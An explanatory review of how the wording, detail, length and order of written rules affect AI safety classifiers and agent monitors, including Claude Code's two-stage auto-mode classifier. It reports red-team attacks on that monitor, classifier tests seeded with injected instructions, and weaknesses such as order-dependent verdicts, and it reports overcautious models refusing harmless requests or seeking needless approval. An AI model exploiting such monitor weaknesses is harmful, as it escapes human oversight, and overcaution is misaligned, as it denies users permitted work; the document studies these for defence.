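A classifier has difficulty distinguishing violations from harmless content in boundary cases. The claim that emphasis leaves harmless cases alone assumes that the classifier can already make this distinction and only needs a stronger instruction to act on it. If emphatic wording lowers the classifier's cut-off for flagging content, it lowers it for a customer's tip as well as for a disguised advertisement.

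Emphasis could still improve separation if the classifier had been overlooking the rule altogether, since a reminder might make it check each post against the rule. A classifier could overlook a rule in a long policy prompt, but whether this happens is an empirical question.

Researchers have studied the side effects of safety instructions mostly in chatbots that refuse requests. An early paper, which introduced XSTest in 2024, showed that safety-oriented system prompts can increase refusals of both unsafe and safe requests. The averages that Gupta and Tanwisuth report suggest that wrong refusals can increase proportionally more than correct ones. For a model with their average d′ (about 2.37) and average c, switching from prompts that stressed answering to prompts that stressed refusing would raise correct refusals from 74% to 81% (a relative increase of about a tenth) and refusals of harmless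 requests from 4.1% to 6.9% (about two thirds).

These prompts differ in what they prioritise as well as in how forceful they are, so comparing them doesn't test emphasis alone. Some come close, such as "Be safety-first when responding", which gives safety a higher priority without explaining how to decide what is unsafe.

The study also varied how detailed the prompts were. Vague prompts only named a priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the most detailed ones added instructions for uncertain cases. Averaged over all prompt families, c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 as detail increased, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Only the change in c was statistically significant. The same was true when Gupta and Tanwisuth analyzed only the ten open-weight models, and when they analyzed all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

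The models became readier to refuse when given the most detailed prompts, even though most of the ones the paper lists tell the model to ask a clarifying question if it is unsure, and one warns against refusing harmless analysis. The paper's example of such a prompt does tell the model to refuse by default if it is unsure, but the prompts as a group don't test a rule like "when in doubt, flag". One explanation for the result is that more text about safety makes a model more cautious even when the text doesn't ask for caution. If so, an owner who adds forceful sentences to a policy prompt may get a stricter classifier partly because the prompt now contains more text about safety.

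A language model decided which responses counted as refusals, and its labels matched one human rater's on only 69% of 105 responses. Most disagreements were over responses that offered limited, safe help. The model agreed with the rater on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals, so the measure used to calculate c and d′ is probably more reliable than the overall agreement rate suggests.

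### What developers now advise

Current prompting guides from the two largest developers mostly advise against forceful language. The guides cover assistants and agents, not classifiers, but the mistakes they warn about are much like false alarms.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Prompts written to make older models use a tool often enough may make these models use it too often. The guide recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". For Opus 4.6, it also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]", which has the same structure as "when in doubt, flag", causes overuse. Anthropic gives no figures for this advice. It also recommends rechecking advice about a named model before applying it to another, and both models have newer successors.

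The guide suggests giving a reason for a rule instead of stating it more forcefully. According to Anthropic, "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A reason may help because the model can infer the rule's purpose from it. On the gardening forum, the reason "members complained about sales pitches they hadn't asked for" would suggest that a requested pitch is fine, so it clarifies what the rule covers more than it adds emphasis.

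OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends stating each instruction once. Repeating instructions such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model request approval for safe actions that the user expects it to take. Repetition thus causes the same trade-off of fewer misses but more false alarms. In some internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, though OpenAI treats this range as only a rough guide. Its advice on shortening prompts covers examples and tools as well as repeated instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to removing repetition alone.

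Safety rules are a partial exception. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises keeping "ALWAYS", "NEVER" and "must" for things that never vary, and it includes safety rules among them. For judgement calls, it recommends decision rules. A safety policy usually contains both kinds of instruction, so this advice doesn't justify putting the whole policy in capitals. For example, "Never approve an action that sends passwords to an outside server" has few exceptions, but deciding whether a particular message counts as harassment is a judgement call, even though the rule against harassment is a safety rule.

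Strong wording can also create conflicts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company had been overconstraining Claude Code. A single request could include both "DO NOT add comments" and an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate. The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so. Capitals don't resolve this kind of conflict, because they don't specify when the other instruction should take priority.

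### Deliberate strictness in Claude Code

Strict wording can be useful when the rest of the system can correct the false alarms it causes, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The first stage of its two-stage classifier processes the user's messages and the agent's actions, then outputs a single yes-or-no token without reasoning. Its prompt ends with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the first stage flags an action, the second processes the same material, but its prompt ends with an instruction to reason carefully. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

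Anthropic reports the following error rates. The last two rows apply the formulas for separation and strictness to the figures for real actions.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Separation, d′ | 2.88 | 3.61 |
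| Strictness, c (lower is stricter) | −0.07 | 0.85 |

Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage would stop about 850, and the second would release all but 40 of those. But the second stage also releases some dangerous actions, and it can't catch any that the first stage let through, so the first stage has to be strict.

The second stage seems to be not only less strict than the first but also better at distinguishing what should be blocked from what shouldn't, probably because it reasons. If only strictness had changed, lowering the false-positive rate to 0.4% would have cut recall to about 59%, but recall was 83%. The two stages differ in both their final instruction and whether they reason, so these figures don't isolate the effect of "err on the side of blocking".

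The 52 dangerous actions are also a small sample. A 17% miss rate is about nine cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

This arrangement works because a false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check. Even if the second stage repeats the mistake, the agent usually has to retry only once, since it receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. On a forum where a single classifier removes posts, the same instruction would cause it to remove harmless ones.

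Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures from different tests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Because these were clear violations, the results are weak evidence about boundary cases, and neither figure is comparable with the 17% above.

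Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the classifier had only become stricter, it should still have caught all of the attacks it caught before, apart from random variation. But the post doesn't include a new false-positive rate, so greater strictness may still account for part of the gain.

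### An experiment that would isolate emphasis

No published study seems to vary only how emphatically a safety classifier's rule is worded and measure both false positives and false negatives. The experiment would not be hard to run. It needs a few hundred labelled posts, including many borderline posts that break the rule and many that don't. The classifier would label every post under a plain, an emphatic and a more specific version of the rule.

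The emphatic and specified rules could be the ones at the start of this section. The plain rule needs neutral text to bring it to the same length:

```
PLAIN, WITH NEUTRAL TEXT
Flag posts that advertise. This forum is for gardeners. Members post questions, photographs and advice here throughout the year, and posts appear in order of date.
```

This version also has 26 words. A careful experimenter would keep the rule in the same place in each prompt and match the number of tokens rather than words, because words in capitals often split into more tokens. Each version also needs several wordings. Paraphrasing alone can change verdicts, so one emphatic prompt beating one plain prompt would be weak evidence that emphasis helps.

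With a decision model, the fairest way to compare the two rules is to lower the threshold under the plain rule until that rule wrongly flags as many harmless posts as the emphatic one, then compare recall. If recall is the same, emphasis did nothing that lowering the threshold couldn't do. If the emphatic rule catches more violations, that is some evidence for emphasis. With a classifier that answers only yes or no, d′ and c allow a rougher version of this comparison. Harmless boundary cases, such as customers' tips, need to be counted separately.

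Another useful test would be to run the emphatic rule without "When in doubt, flag". That sentence is a direct instruction to be strict and could produce the whole effect, which would mean the capitals and the "never" had little effect.

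## Spelling out what a rule covers and what it does not

One of the rules that Beno tested on coding agents forbids permanent deletion. Its short form is a single sentence: an action breaks the rule if it permanently deletes or empties files, database records or other stored data, without leaving them in a trash folder. This can be hard to apply to particular actions. The table gives verdicts from a longer version of the rule and the reason a reader of the short version might hesitate.

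| Action | Permanent deletion? | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder of downloaded code libraries | Yes | One command brings the folder back |
| Emptying a log file but keeping the file | Yes | The file still exists |
| Overwriting a file with new text | No, another rule covers it | The old text is gone |
| Deleting a branch in Git, which tracks versions of code | No, another rule covers it | Work may be lost |
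| Saving a script that contains a delete command | No | Running the script would delete something |

A careful person who had only the short rule could answer several of these either way. A classifier still has to give an answer, and when the rule doesn't settle a case, that answer depends on its training.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models fill gaps in a prompt the way its owner would want. They collected 60 requirements for three writing tasks, left some out of each prompt and checked the answers. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, that share was 22.9%. When the model was updated, the rate at which it met a requirement was nearly twice as likely to drop by more than 20% if the requirement was unstated. These percentages come from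 writing tasks and don't carry over to classifiers, but the exceptions in a safety policy are also requirements that apply only in certain circumstances.

Specification fills the gaps in a rule with inclusions and exclusions. An inclusion lists something that counts as a violation even though a reader might think it harmless, such as deleting a folder that is easy to restore. An exclusion lists something harmless that looks like a violation, such as a delete command quoted in a note. If the classifier applies both, violations it used to miss score higher and hard negatives score lower. The scores of the two groups then overlap less, so recall can rise while the false-positive rate falls, which changing the threshold cannot achieve.

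A rule that describes only what it covers, or only what it does not, is riskier than one that describes both. A list of inclusions alone may make the classifier flag anything similar, and a list of exclusions alone may make it excuse real violations. The policies in *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model built to apply written policies, therefore include both, as does OpenAI's recommended prompt.

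### Beno's experiment

Beno compared short and long versions of the same rules on 2,643 synthetic tool calls from 106 development scenarios. A tool call is a single action that a coding agent proposes, such as running a command or sending a message. The calls included hazardous actions, hard negatives built to resemble them, and actions containing instructions aimed at the classifier. Each call had labels for 28 rules. The main results cover the 23 rules that require blocking an action or asking the user about it, and that a classifier can judge from the call alone.

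GPT-6 wrote the calls and their first labels. Claude Opus 5.5 then relabelled them all under a written rulebook without seeing GPT-6's labels, and the two models agreed on 99.9% of them. Beno held out 44 whole scenarios, containing 1,108 calls, and sealed them before running any classifier. Splitting by scenario matters because two calls from the same scenario can be near copies.

The short version of each rule was a name and a one-sentence definition. The long version added lists of examples that break the rule and counterexamples that don't. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 each wrote a full set of lists from the definitions, the rulebook and some instructions. Neither was given the test cases, their labels, any results or the other's lists. Beno ran both versions on 21 decision models and two general language models, with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

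Claude's lists raised recall on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and lowered the false-positive rate on 21. GPT-6's lists raised recall by 1.9 to 22.5 points, though for two models the interval around the gain included zero, and lowered the false-positive rate on 21 models. The models that had done worst with the short rules mostly gained the most.

The table shows two contrasting cases. The last two columns give separation and strictness, calculated from the recall and false-positive rate pooled over the 23 rules. These two values are rough summaries because some rules are harder than others.

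| Model and rule text | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmless actions interrupted | d′ | c (lower is stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, definitions | 89.3% | 2.49% | 30.6% | 3.20 | 0.36 |
| Jev 1.14, with Claude's lists | 98.2% | 0.83% | 4.8% | 4.49 | 0.15 |
| Clef Flash, definitions | 54.0% | 0.46% | 12.3% | 2.70 | 1.25 |
| Clef Flash, with Claude's lists | 80.1% | 0.70% | 11.1% | 3.30 | 0.81 |

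Jev's result is hard to explain by a change in strictness, because misses and false alarms both fell. Misses fell from about 170 to 30 across about 1,600 violations, and false alarms fell from about 585 to 195 across about 23,500 harmless combinations of action and rule. If Beno had kept the short rules and raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to the same 0.83%, recall would have dropped to roughly 79% under the usual assumptions.

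Interruptions fell even more sharply than false alarms, from 77 to 12 of 252 harmless actions, because false alarms on many separate rules add up. The size of that reduction is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 13 to 41 percentage points.

Clef Flash, a smaller model from Cloudflare, became both stricter and better at telling cases apart. Its false-positive rate rose by about half. If it had only become stricter, that rise would have brought its recall to about 60%, so strictness explains perhaps six of the 26 points of recall it gained. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the only other model whose false-positive rate rose. It was also the only one of the 23 models to interrupt more harmless actions, 16.3% instead of 11.9%. Its owner would have had to decide whether 23 points of extra recall justified these increases.

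### Content or format

The long rules differ from the short ones in the boundaries they state, but also in their length, their list format, and their use of command names that appear in the test cases. A model might just match "rm -rf" in the rule to "rm -rf" in the action. Beno ran several controls to see which of these differences mattered.

The preamble is a block of general instructions to judge each rule independently and ignore commands inside the action. An early version of the product repeated it in every rule, and the later version sent it once. Beno made this change at the same time as adding the lists, so the early comparison mixed two edits. The figures above come from a rerun that controlled for this by sending the preamble once in both versions. Removing the repetition alone raised recall on 11 models and lowered it on 12. The shifts were as large as 11 points on a weak model,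 though the runs took place on different dates.

In another control, Beno replaced every command, tool and path name in Claude's lists with a description of what it does, but kept ordinary words such as "push" and "reset". Recall on the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less, so they hadn't been relying on exact names. Six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points, with Clef Flash losing the most. Microsoft-Decision-1's false-positive rate rose by 0.35 points even though its recall was stable.

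Beno also had the listed inclusions and exclusions rewritten as paragraphs and tested them on four models. For three strong models, including Jev, recall stayed within half a point of what it was with lists, and false-positive rates were the same or lower. Clef Flash's recall fell by 6.4 points, but it kept about three quarters of the gain that lists had given it over the short definitions.

For strong models, then, the content seems to matter most. Lucky phrasing is also an unlikely explanation for the higher recall, because Claude's lists, GPT-6's lists, the version without names and the prose version all gave Jev a recall of about 98%, while the definitions gave it about 89% with the preamble in either position. A single long text could have beaten a single short one by luck, since Jev's accuracy on one question had ranged over 24 points across wordings with the same meaning. Beno didn't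 reword the definitions themselves, so a better one-sentence rule might narrow the gap. For weaker models, format and familiar names matter as well, so a team using one would do well to keep both.

None of these controls tests length, but Park, Kim and Shim (2026) did in *PolicyGuard*. Their classifier stops developers from sending passwords, personal data or business secrets to a coding agent. Its policy has 106 lines, including decision criteria and 12 examples. They gave this policy to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in ordinary language and as JSON, a structured data format. They also tried a single line asking the model to classify the message as "allow", "block" or "review". To test length, they tried irrelevant Wikipedia text as long as the policy.

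Their main measure is the effective block rate, the share of sensitive messages that the classifier blocks or sends to review. This is recall with "review" counted as a catch. Their false-positive rate counts harmless messages that the classifier blocks. The last two columns below again come from the standard formulas.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Effective block rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
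|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in natural language | 96.8% | 96.5% | 3.0% | 3.69 | 0.03 |
| Policy as JSON | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1.3% | 3.68 | 0.39 |
| One line | 64.6% | 60.1% | 1.6% | 2.40 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant text | 61.4% | 59.2% | 13.8% | 1.32 | 0.43 |

Extra length clearly did not cause the improvement. With irrelevant text in the prompt, the classifier caught no more sensitive messages than with the single line and raised about nine times as many false alarms. However, the single line is a weak baseline because it doesn't define "sensitive". It shows how the classifier performs with no rule at all, whereas Beno's short version at least included a definition.

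Park and colleagues conclude that natural language works better than JSON, and the difference in accuracy is statistically significant. But the two rates suggest that separation is almost identical for the two formats and that the JSON version is just more lenient, a difference that a change in strictness could remove.

The reported figures are not quite consistent, though. The test had 368 sensitive and 559 harmless messages, so the JSON version's two rates imply about 34 errors and an accuracy of 96%, not 90.7%. Accuracy may count "review" verdicts as errors while the false-positive rate ignores them, but Park and colleagues report that under 2% of verdicts were "review", too few to explain the gap. The comparison between formats is therefore best left open, but having a policy at all gives a large advantage on every measure.

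They also hid a separate holdout of 217 messages from whoever wrote the policy, and the classifier got all of them right. On the final test of 927 messages, it made 30 errors. If the two sets had been equally hard and the errors independent, the chance of a perfect score on the holdout would have been less than one in a thousand. The holdout was probably easier, so the final test is the better guide to the classifier's accuracy.

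Many of the 30 errors involve cases that the policy covers in little detail. Seven of the 17 false alarms were questions about procedures that contained no secret, such as how to rotate an access key. Another five were test data with realistic but clearly invented values. The policy gives conflicting instructions for these, because it tells the classifier to block test credentials that follow a real format and to allow obviously synthetic values. Adding a sentence that says which instruction applies might help more than reformatting the policy.

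### Whose line the labels follow

The most serious objection to Beno's result is that the labelling models and the people who wrote the long rules used the same rulebook, much of which the short rules left out. When a classifier with only the short rule let an action through, it may have reasonably applied the rule more narrowly than the labellers did. Beno acknowledges this. Some of the gain therefore comes from telling the classifier what the labellers had already decided, and the results don't separate that part from any gain on cases that the short rule already settled.

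Human labellers have the same problem. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses instructions for sorting statements about European summits into categories such as credit-claiming and blame-shifting. After several rounds of training and discussion, the original team reached an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published instructions reached about 0.43. The original team seems to have separated the categories partly by habits that the instructions did not record, and a model given only the published text lacks that information too.

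Clearer instructions can help people as well as models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), three doctoral students, labelled texts from 14 political science studies without discussing hard cases, and gave the same instructions to 13 language models. When they clarified a vague set of instructions, they agreed more with one another, and the more capable models agreed more with them. The students' closer agreement indicates that the original instructions were ambiguous.

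The objection is more damaging to some claims than to others. An owner who wants a classifier to apply their policy needs this transfer from rulebook to prompt, so the resulting gain is real. But Jev's 98.2% measures agreement with one rulebook. It doesn't show that the model became better at recognising danger in general, or that the rulebook's limits are sensible.

The two models that produced the labels also wrote the lists. They may interpret the rules in similar ways, which would inflate both the 99.9% agreement and the gain. People reviewed only development cases before the test, and afterwards one person audited one model's misses.

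Beno also reused the holdout. He commissioned the long texts after seeing aggregate results for each rule, and he designed several controls after seeing earlier results. To check whether the findings depended on the original scenarios, he had 16 new scenarios made, with 320 cases. In a follow-up on these, Claude's lists raised recall on 22 of 23 models and lowered both the false-positive rate and unnecessary interruptions on 21. Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6% and its false-positive rate fell from 3.22% to 1.15%, raising d′ from 2.87 to 3.98. It interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15. Clef Flash again gained recall, from 50.1% to 69.7%, but interrupted seven harmless actions, up from three.

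Jev's recall gain was slightly larger on the new scenarios than on the old ones, which would be unexpected if the gain came from tuning to the old holdout. But both scores were lower on the new scenarios, so 98% looks optimistic for unfamiliar work. Beno calls the follow-up exploratory because earlier runs had used these scenarios, and the same two models made and labelled the new cases.

Changes in the hosted models are a smaller concern. Recall on two models changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points between identical requests sent two weeks apart. This casts doubt on small differences in recall between texts, but it is well below most of the gains. Beno also ran the short and long rules for the main comparison in the same period.

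Beno has a reason to favor this result because he works for Agent Approve, which is bringing to market a similar policy engine whose default rules use examples and counterexamples. However, the short rules he found inadequate came from his own product's earlier design, and he has published the data, rule texts and test code, so others can repeat the comparison.

Beno's cases and those in *PolicyGuard* are all synthetic. The best evidence from real content comes from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), in which Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. They gave models that read both text and images several versions of Bluesky's policy. One version had only the labels and short descriptions, 242 words in total. Another added 1,198 words on the labels' scope and exceptions, such as allowing crude language aimed at a situation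 rather than a person.

With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. The added details roughly halved the share flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. They changed few verdicts, as one would expect from a clearer boundary. For two of the models, 95–96% of random posts kept the same verdict under every version of the policy.

Majumdar and colleagues don't report recall for each version, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better separating violations from permitted posts. Only 2.7% of random posts broke the policy. With so few violations, a classifier that flags too much can raise its F1 by becoming more lenient, even if it misses a few more violations. A second set, made up of unmoderated posts that closely resemble ones Bluesky had moderated, is more informative because about 35% of them were violations, so leniency hurts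 F1 more. F1 rose on this set too, though by less, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the classifier got better at telling the two apart.

### Where added detail fails

Longer definitions don't always help. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) built definitions of hate speech from interchangeable parts and tested them on three small models. Llama 3 8B scored best with no definition at all on two of three test sets. With any definition, it missed less hate speech but also tended to flag more harmless posts, so the definitions seem to have made it stricter more than they improved its judgement. The scores without a definition may be inflated, because Llama 3 may have seen one of the test sets in training.

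Most of the parts added to the hate speech definition explained the concept in more detail but didn't settle how to classify any particular case. One, for example, explained that a target could be someone the attacker only believes belongs to a group. The parts that did address a type of case had clearer effects. Mistral 7B misclassified 34.8% of misleading harmless posts when given no definition, and 23.3% when given a definition stating that attacks on a person's character, ideas or opinions don't count as hate speech.

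But with that exclusion, Mistral's error rate on hateful posts with disguised spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. (The paper also prints 29.2% for another group of hateful posts, so one of the two may be a misprint, but both would be increases.) With a definition stating that hate can be implicit or coded, errors fell in all three groups. Melis and colleagues tested one phrasing of each part on old and small models, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern, which is that an exclusion on its own can make a classifier more lenient on cases the exclusion doesn't cover.

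Their tests also included posts that quote a hateful sentence to condemn it. Llama 3 got 93.75% of these wrong. The exception for attacks on character or opinions does not cover such posts, so a policy writer would need a separate exclusion for them.

Spelling out a rule seems to help most where the short version is vaguest. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) used an automated system to expand brief policies with material from the web. Average F1 rose from 0.752 to 0.792 with Llama 3.1 8B as the classifier, and from 0.810 to 0.831 with Qwen2.5 7B. Most of the gain came from subjective categories such as harassment and violence. For sexual content, which the short policy already specified well, the score changed by less than 0.01.

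Some models also can't make much use of a detailed policy. Park and colleagues refined their policy on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and then gave it unchanged to three other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86.4% of sensitive messages and wrongly blocked 1.8% of harmless ones, while Llama 3.1 8B caught 64.1% and wrongly blocked 14.7%.

Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on a fixed list of harms, responded only partly when Majumdar and colleagues replaced its own categories with Bluesky's policy. The share of random posts it flagged fell from 11.5% to 7.5%, and its recall rose from 42% to 50%. Llama 4 Scout, a general model, flagged 6.7% under the same policy and had a recall of 83%. If a model does not apply a clear exclusion, changing the model is likely to help more than adding another sentence to the prompt.

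### Deciding what to add

A wrong verdict doesn't necessarily mean the rule needs more text. Tai and Li propose finding the categories with the most errors, then having a person read five to ten of the affected cases alongside the written rule. Each case gets one of four diagnoses, which the gardening forum's advertising rule can illustrate.

- **Model error.** The classifier passes "Spring sale at my nursery, 20% off all roses". The rule already covers this, so more text on what counts as advertising is unlikely to help.
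- **Wrong label.** A labeller marked a customer's tip as advertising, although the rule calls such tips safe. The label needs correcting.
- **Defective rule.** A member gives away a plant and mentions their shop in passing. One criterion makes the post safe and another arguably makes it a violation, so the rule should say which applies.
- **Undecided policy.** A member sells surplus seedlings at cost. The rule doesn't say whether covering one's costs counts as earning money.

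Tai and Li revise the text only for defects of the third kind, and only if the same problem recurs in most of the cases reviewed. They change one entry at a time and choose the changes before looking at the holdout. In two sets of political science instructions, the edits reduced the targeted errors on unseen texts. Some edits also worked on a second model, while the effects of others depended on the model.

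The forum's owner needs to decide the seedling case before anyone edits the prompt. If the prompt's author writes "sales at cost are not advertising" to make the classifier match the existing labels, the author has made a new rule for the forum that its members may not agree with.

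## Whether the classifier applies its rules: length, number and order

Suppose the gardening forum's owner changes the advertising rule in the policy prompt to let members sell surplus seedlings at cost. The change can affect a verdict only if the classifier uses that rule when it labels a post about seedlings. If it flags the post just because posts with prices looked like advertising in its training data, editing the rule won't help.

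### Deleting the rule that a case violates

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking cases that violate a policy and deleting only the rules that each case violates. The shortened policy no longer forbids the case, so a classifier that applies its policy should change its verdict to safe. On the forum, this would mean deleting the advertising rule and checking whether "Spring sale at my nursery" is now classified as safe.

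Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, even though its developers trained it to judge content by the user's own policy. In the other cases, it apparently kept flagging content that none of the remaining rules covered.

Li and colleagues also removed the whole policy. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points, and F1 fell from 27–57% to below 6%, because the models called almost everything safe. So DynaGuard responds to having a policy, but often not to the rule that decides the case. It may treat any list of prohibitions as a cue to flag whatever looks bad.

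The flip rates also depend on how readily a model flags content. Judging by its accuracy and F1, Qwen3-4B missed most violations even with the full policy. A model that flags so little may stop flagging a case after almost any change to the prompt, which could account for part of its lead over DynaGuard. The experiment could have tested this by deleting a rule that the case doesn't violate and counting how many verdicts changed anyway, but it had no such control. Li and colleagues were also developing a competing guard.

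Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *AdaGuard*. They built a set of 1,000 cases, half of them violations, including variants in which an AI agent's actions stay the same while the policy's permissions or exceptions change. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy was 64.1% on this set, compared with 80.1% on DynaBench, the benchmark its developers released with it. The gap may arise because DynaGuard relies on familiar kinds of rules, or just as plausibly because its developers designed it for conversations rather than agents' actions.

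### Changing the order of the rules

The order of the rules in a policy usually has no meaning, so a classifier that applies them should give the same verdicts when they are reordered. Li and colleagues tested this by reversing and shuffling the rules.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Cases with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
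| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

Between 11% and 34% of verdicts depended on the order of the rules. Only about 13% of DynaGuard's verdicts changed, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, so most of the changes must have turned a right verdict into a wrong one. GuardReasoner, however, became more accurate with a new order. Reasoning roughly halved Qwen3-4B's share of inconsistent verdicts, and it also helped in the deletion test.

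Models that score quality show the same weakness. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had language models score stories and summaries on several criteria at once. In 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion, the score depended significantly on where the criterion came in the list.

Dave Willner used to lead trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti used to lead civic integrity at Meta. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), they theorize that a policy's categories act like a series of sieves, so content that fits an early category tends to stay there even if a later one fits better. They therefore recommend putting a narrow category before a broader one that contains it, such as child sexual abuse material before sexual content. They also suggest moving a category up the list if missing it would be especially serious, which in effect makes the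 classifier stricter about that category.

This advice comes from their experience with the models of early 2024, and they give no figures. The shuffling results confirm that order matters but don't test whether earlier categories take precedence.

Developers can train a model to depend less on the order of its rules. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training a guard on full rule lists, partial lists, single rules and reworded rules, so that it can't rely on rule order or prompt length. An owner who can't retrain a model can still run the same cases with the rules in two or three orders. If a verdict changes, the policy text doesn't reliably control it.

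### How long a policy can be

Willner and Chakrabarti found that general models tend to lose track of longer instructions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but OpenAI still recommends short policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. It reports that the model gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) worked best in early testing. For a prompt that covers several kinds of harm, OpenAI suggests compressing each policy to 300–600 tokens, including definitions and one or two examples of each verdict.

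OpenAI publishes no data to support these numbers and tells users to experiment. One of its ready-made policies, on dangerous challenges for teenagers, runs to more than 600 tokens, so the range is hardly a firm limit. OpenAI also reports that each additional policy in the prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy".

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. These low scores can make the problem look much larger than it is because of how OpenAI scored the test. It put several policies in one prompt and counted a case as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy, so a model that gets nine policies right and one wrong scores zero for that case.

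The report doesn't give the number of policies. If there were ten, and errors on them were independent, a model would need to be right about 92.6% of the time on each policy to score 46.3% overall. With five policies, it would need to be right only about 85.7% of the time. An owner therefore can't use the score to work out how often the model will be right about a single policy, or how much accuracy falls with each added policy.

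The score is more useful for comparing models on the same test. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, the general model behind the larger safeguard model, 32.5%. The strict scoring magnifies these gaps. With ten policies, the difference between gpt-oss-120b's 32.5% and the larger safeguard model's 46.3% would correspond to a rise from about 89% to 93% accuracy on each policy. On ToxicChat, where OpenAI used one short policy, gpt-oss-120b had an F1 score of 76.7% and the safeguard model 79.3%.

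A classifier can do well with a much longer list of rules if its training included such lists. Feng and colleagues trained their guard on policies of up to 100 rules. Its largest version was 89.5% accurate on the whole test set and 88.4% accurate on cases with 51 to 100 rules. However, the cases with long policies were different from those with short ones, so this isn't a controlled test of length.

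### How false alarms add up

Adding rules also creates a problem that has nothing to do with the model's attention. A harmless case gets through only if no rule wrongly flags it. If each of k rules has a false-positive rate of f, and the rules err independently, then

share of harmless cases flagged = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 23 rules each misfire on 1% of harmless cases, 1 − 0.99^23 gives the 21% mentioned earlier. At the same rate, 10 rules would flag about 10% of harmless cases, 50 would flag 39% and 100 would flag 63%. To keep the total at 1% with 23 rules, each rule could misfire on only about 0.04% of harmless cases.

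False alarms from different rules aren't independent. One odd-looking post may set off several rules at once, and this overlap lowers the total share of harmless items flagged. In Beno's experiment with coding agents, Jev's false alarm rate with the short definitions was 2.49% per rule. If the errors were independent, 44% of harmless actions would be interrupted, but the observed share was 31%. The comparison is rough because the rate per rule also covers actions that broke some other rule. The total still can't be lower than the rate of the worst single rule, and it can only rise as the list grows.

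Each new rule therefore makes the whole classifier stricter, even if nobody changes a threshold. It also raises overall recall in a misleading way, because a post that breaks one rule may get flagged under another that it doesn't break. A team that counts only whether the classifier flagged the post will credit the new rule with detecting a violation.

Feng and colleagues' results for Jev show how false positives can add up across rules. Jev returned a probability for each rule, and they counted a case as a violation if any probability reached 0.5. It caught 88.2% of violations but also flagged 117 of 500 harmless cases (23%). Giving a model the whole policy at once does not solve this problem. GPT-5.2 worked that way and caught 93.8% of violations, but it flagged 42% of the harmless cases.

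### When two rules disagree

The forum's policy treats advertising as safe if another member asked for a seller. Suppose spam becomes a problem, and someone adds a rule that posts linking to an outside shop are violations. A member then replies with a link, "You asked who sells bare-root pears. I do, here's my shop." This post is safe under the old rule but a violation under the new one. Each rule is clear on its own, but the policy doesn't say which takes priority, so the verdict may depend on the order of the rules or on the model's earlier training.

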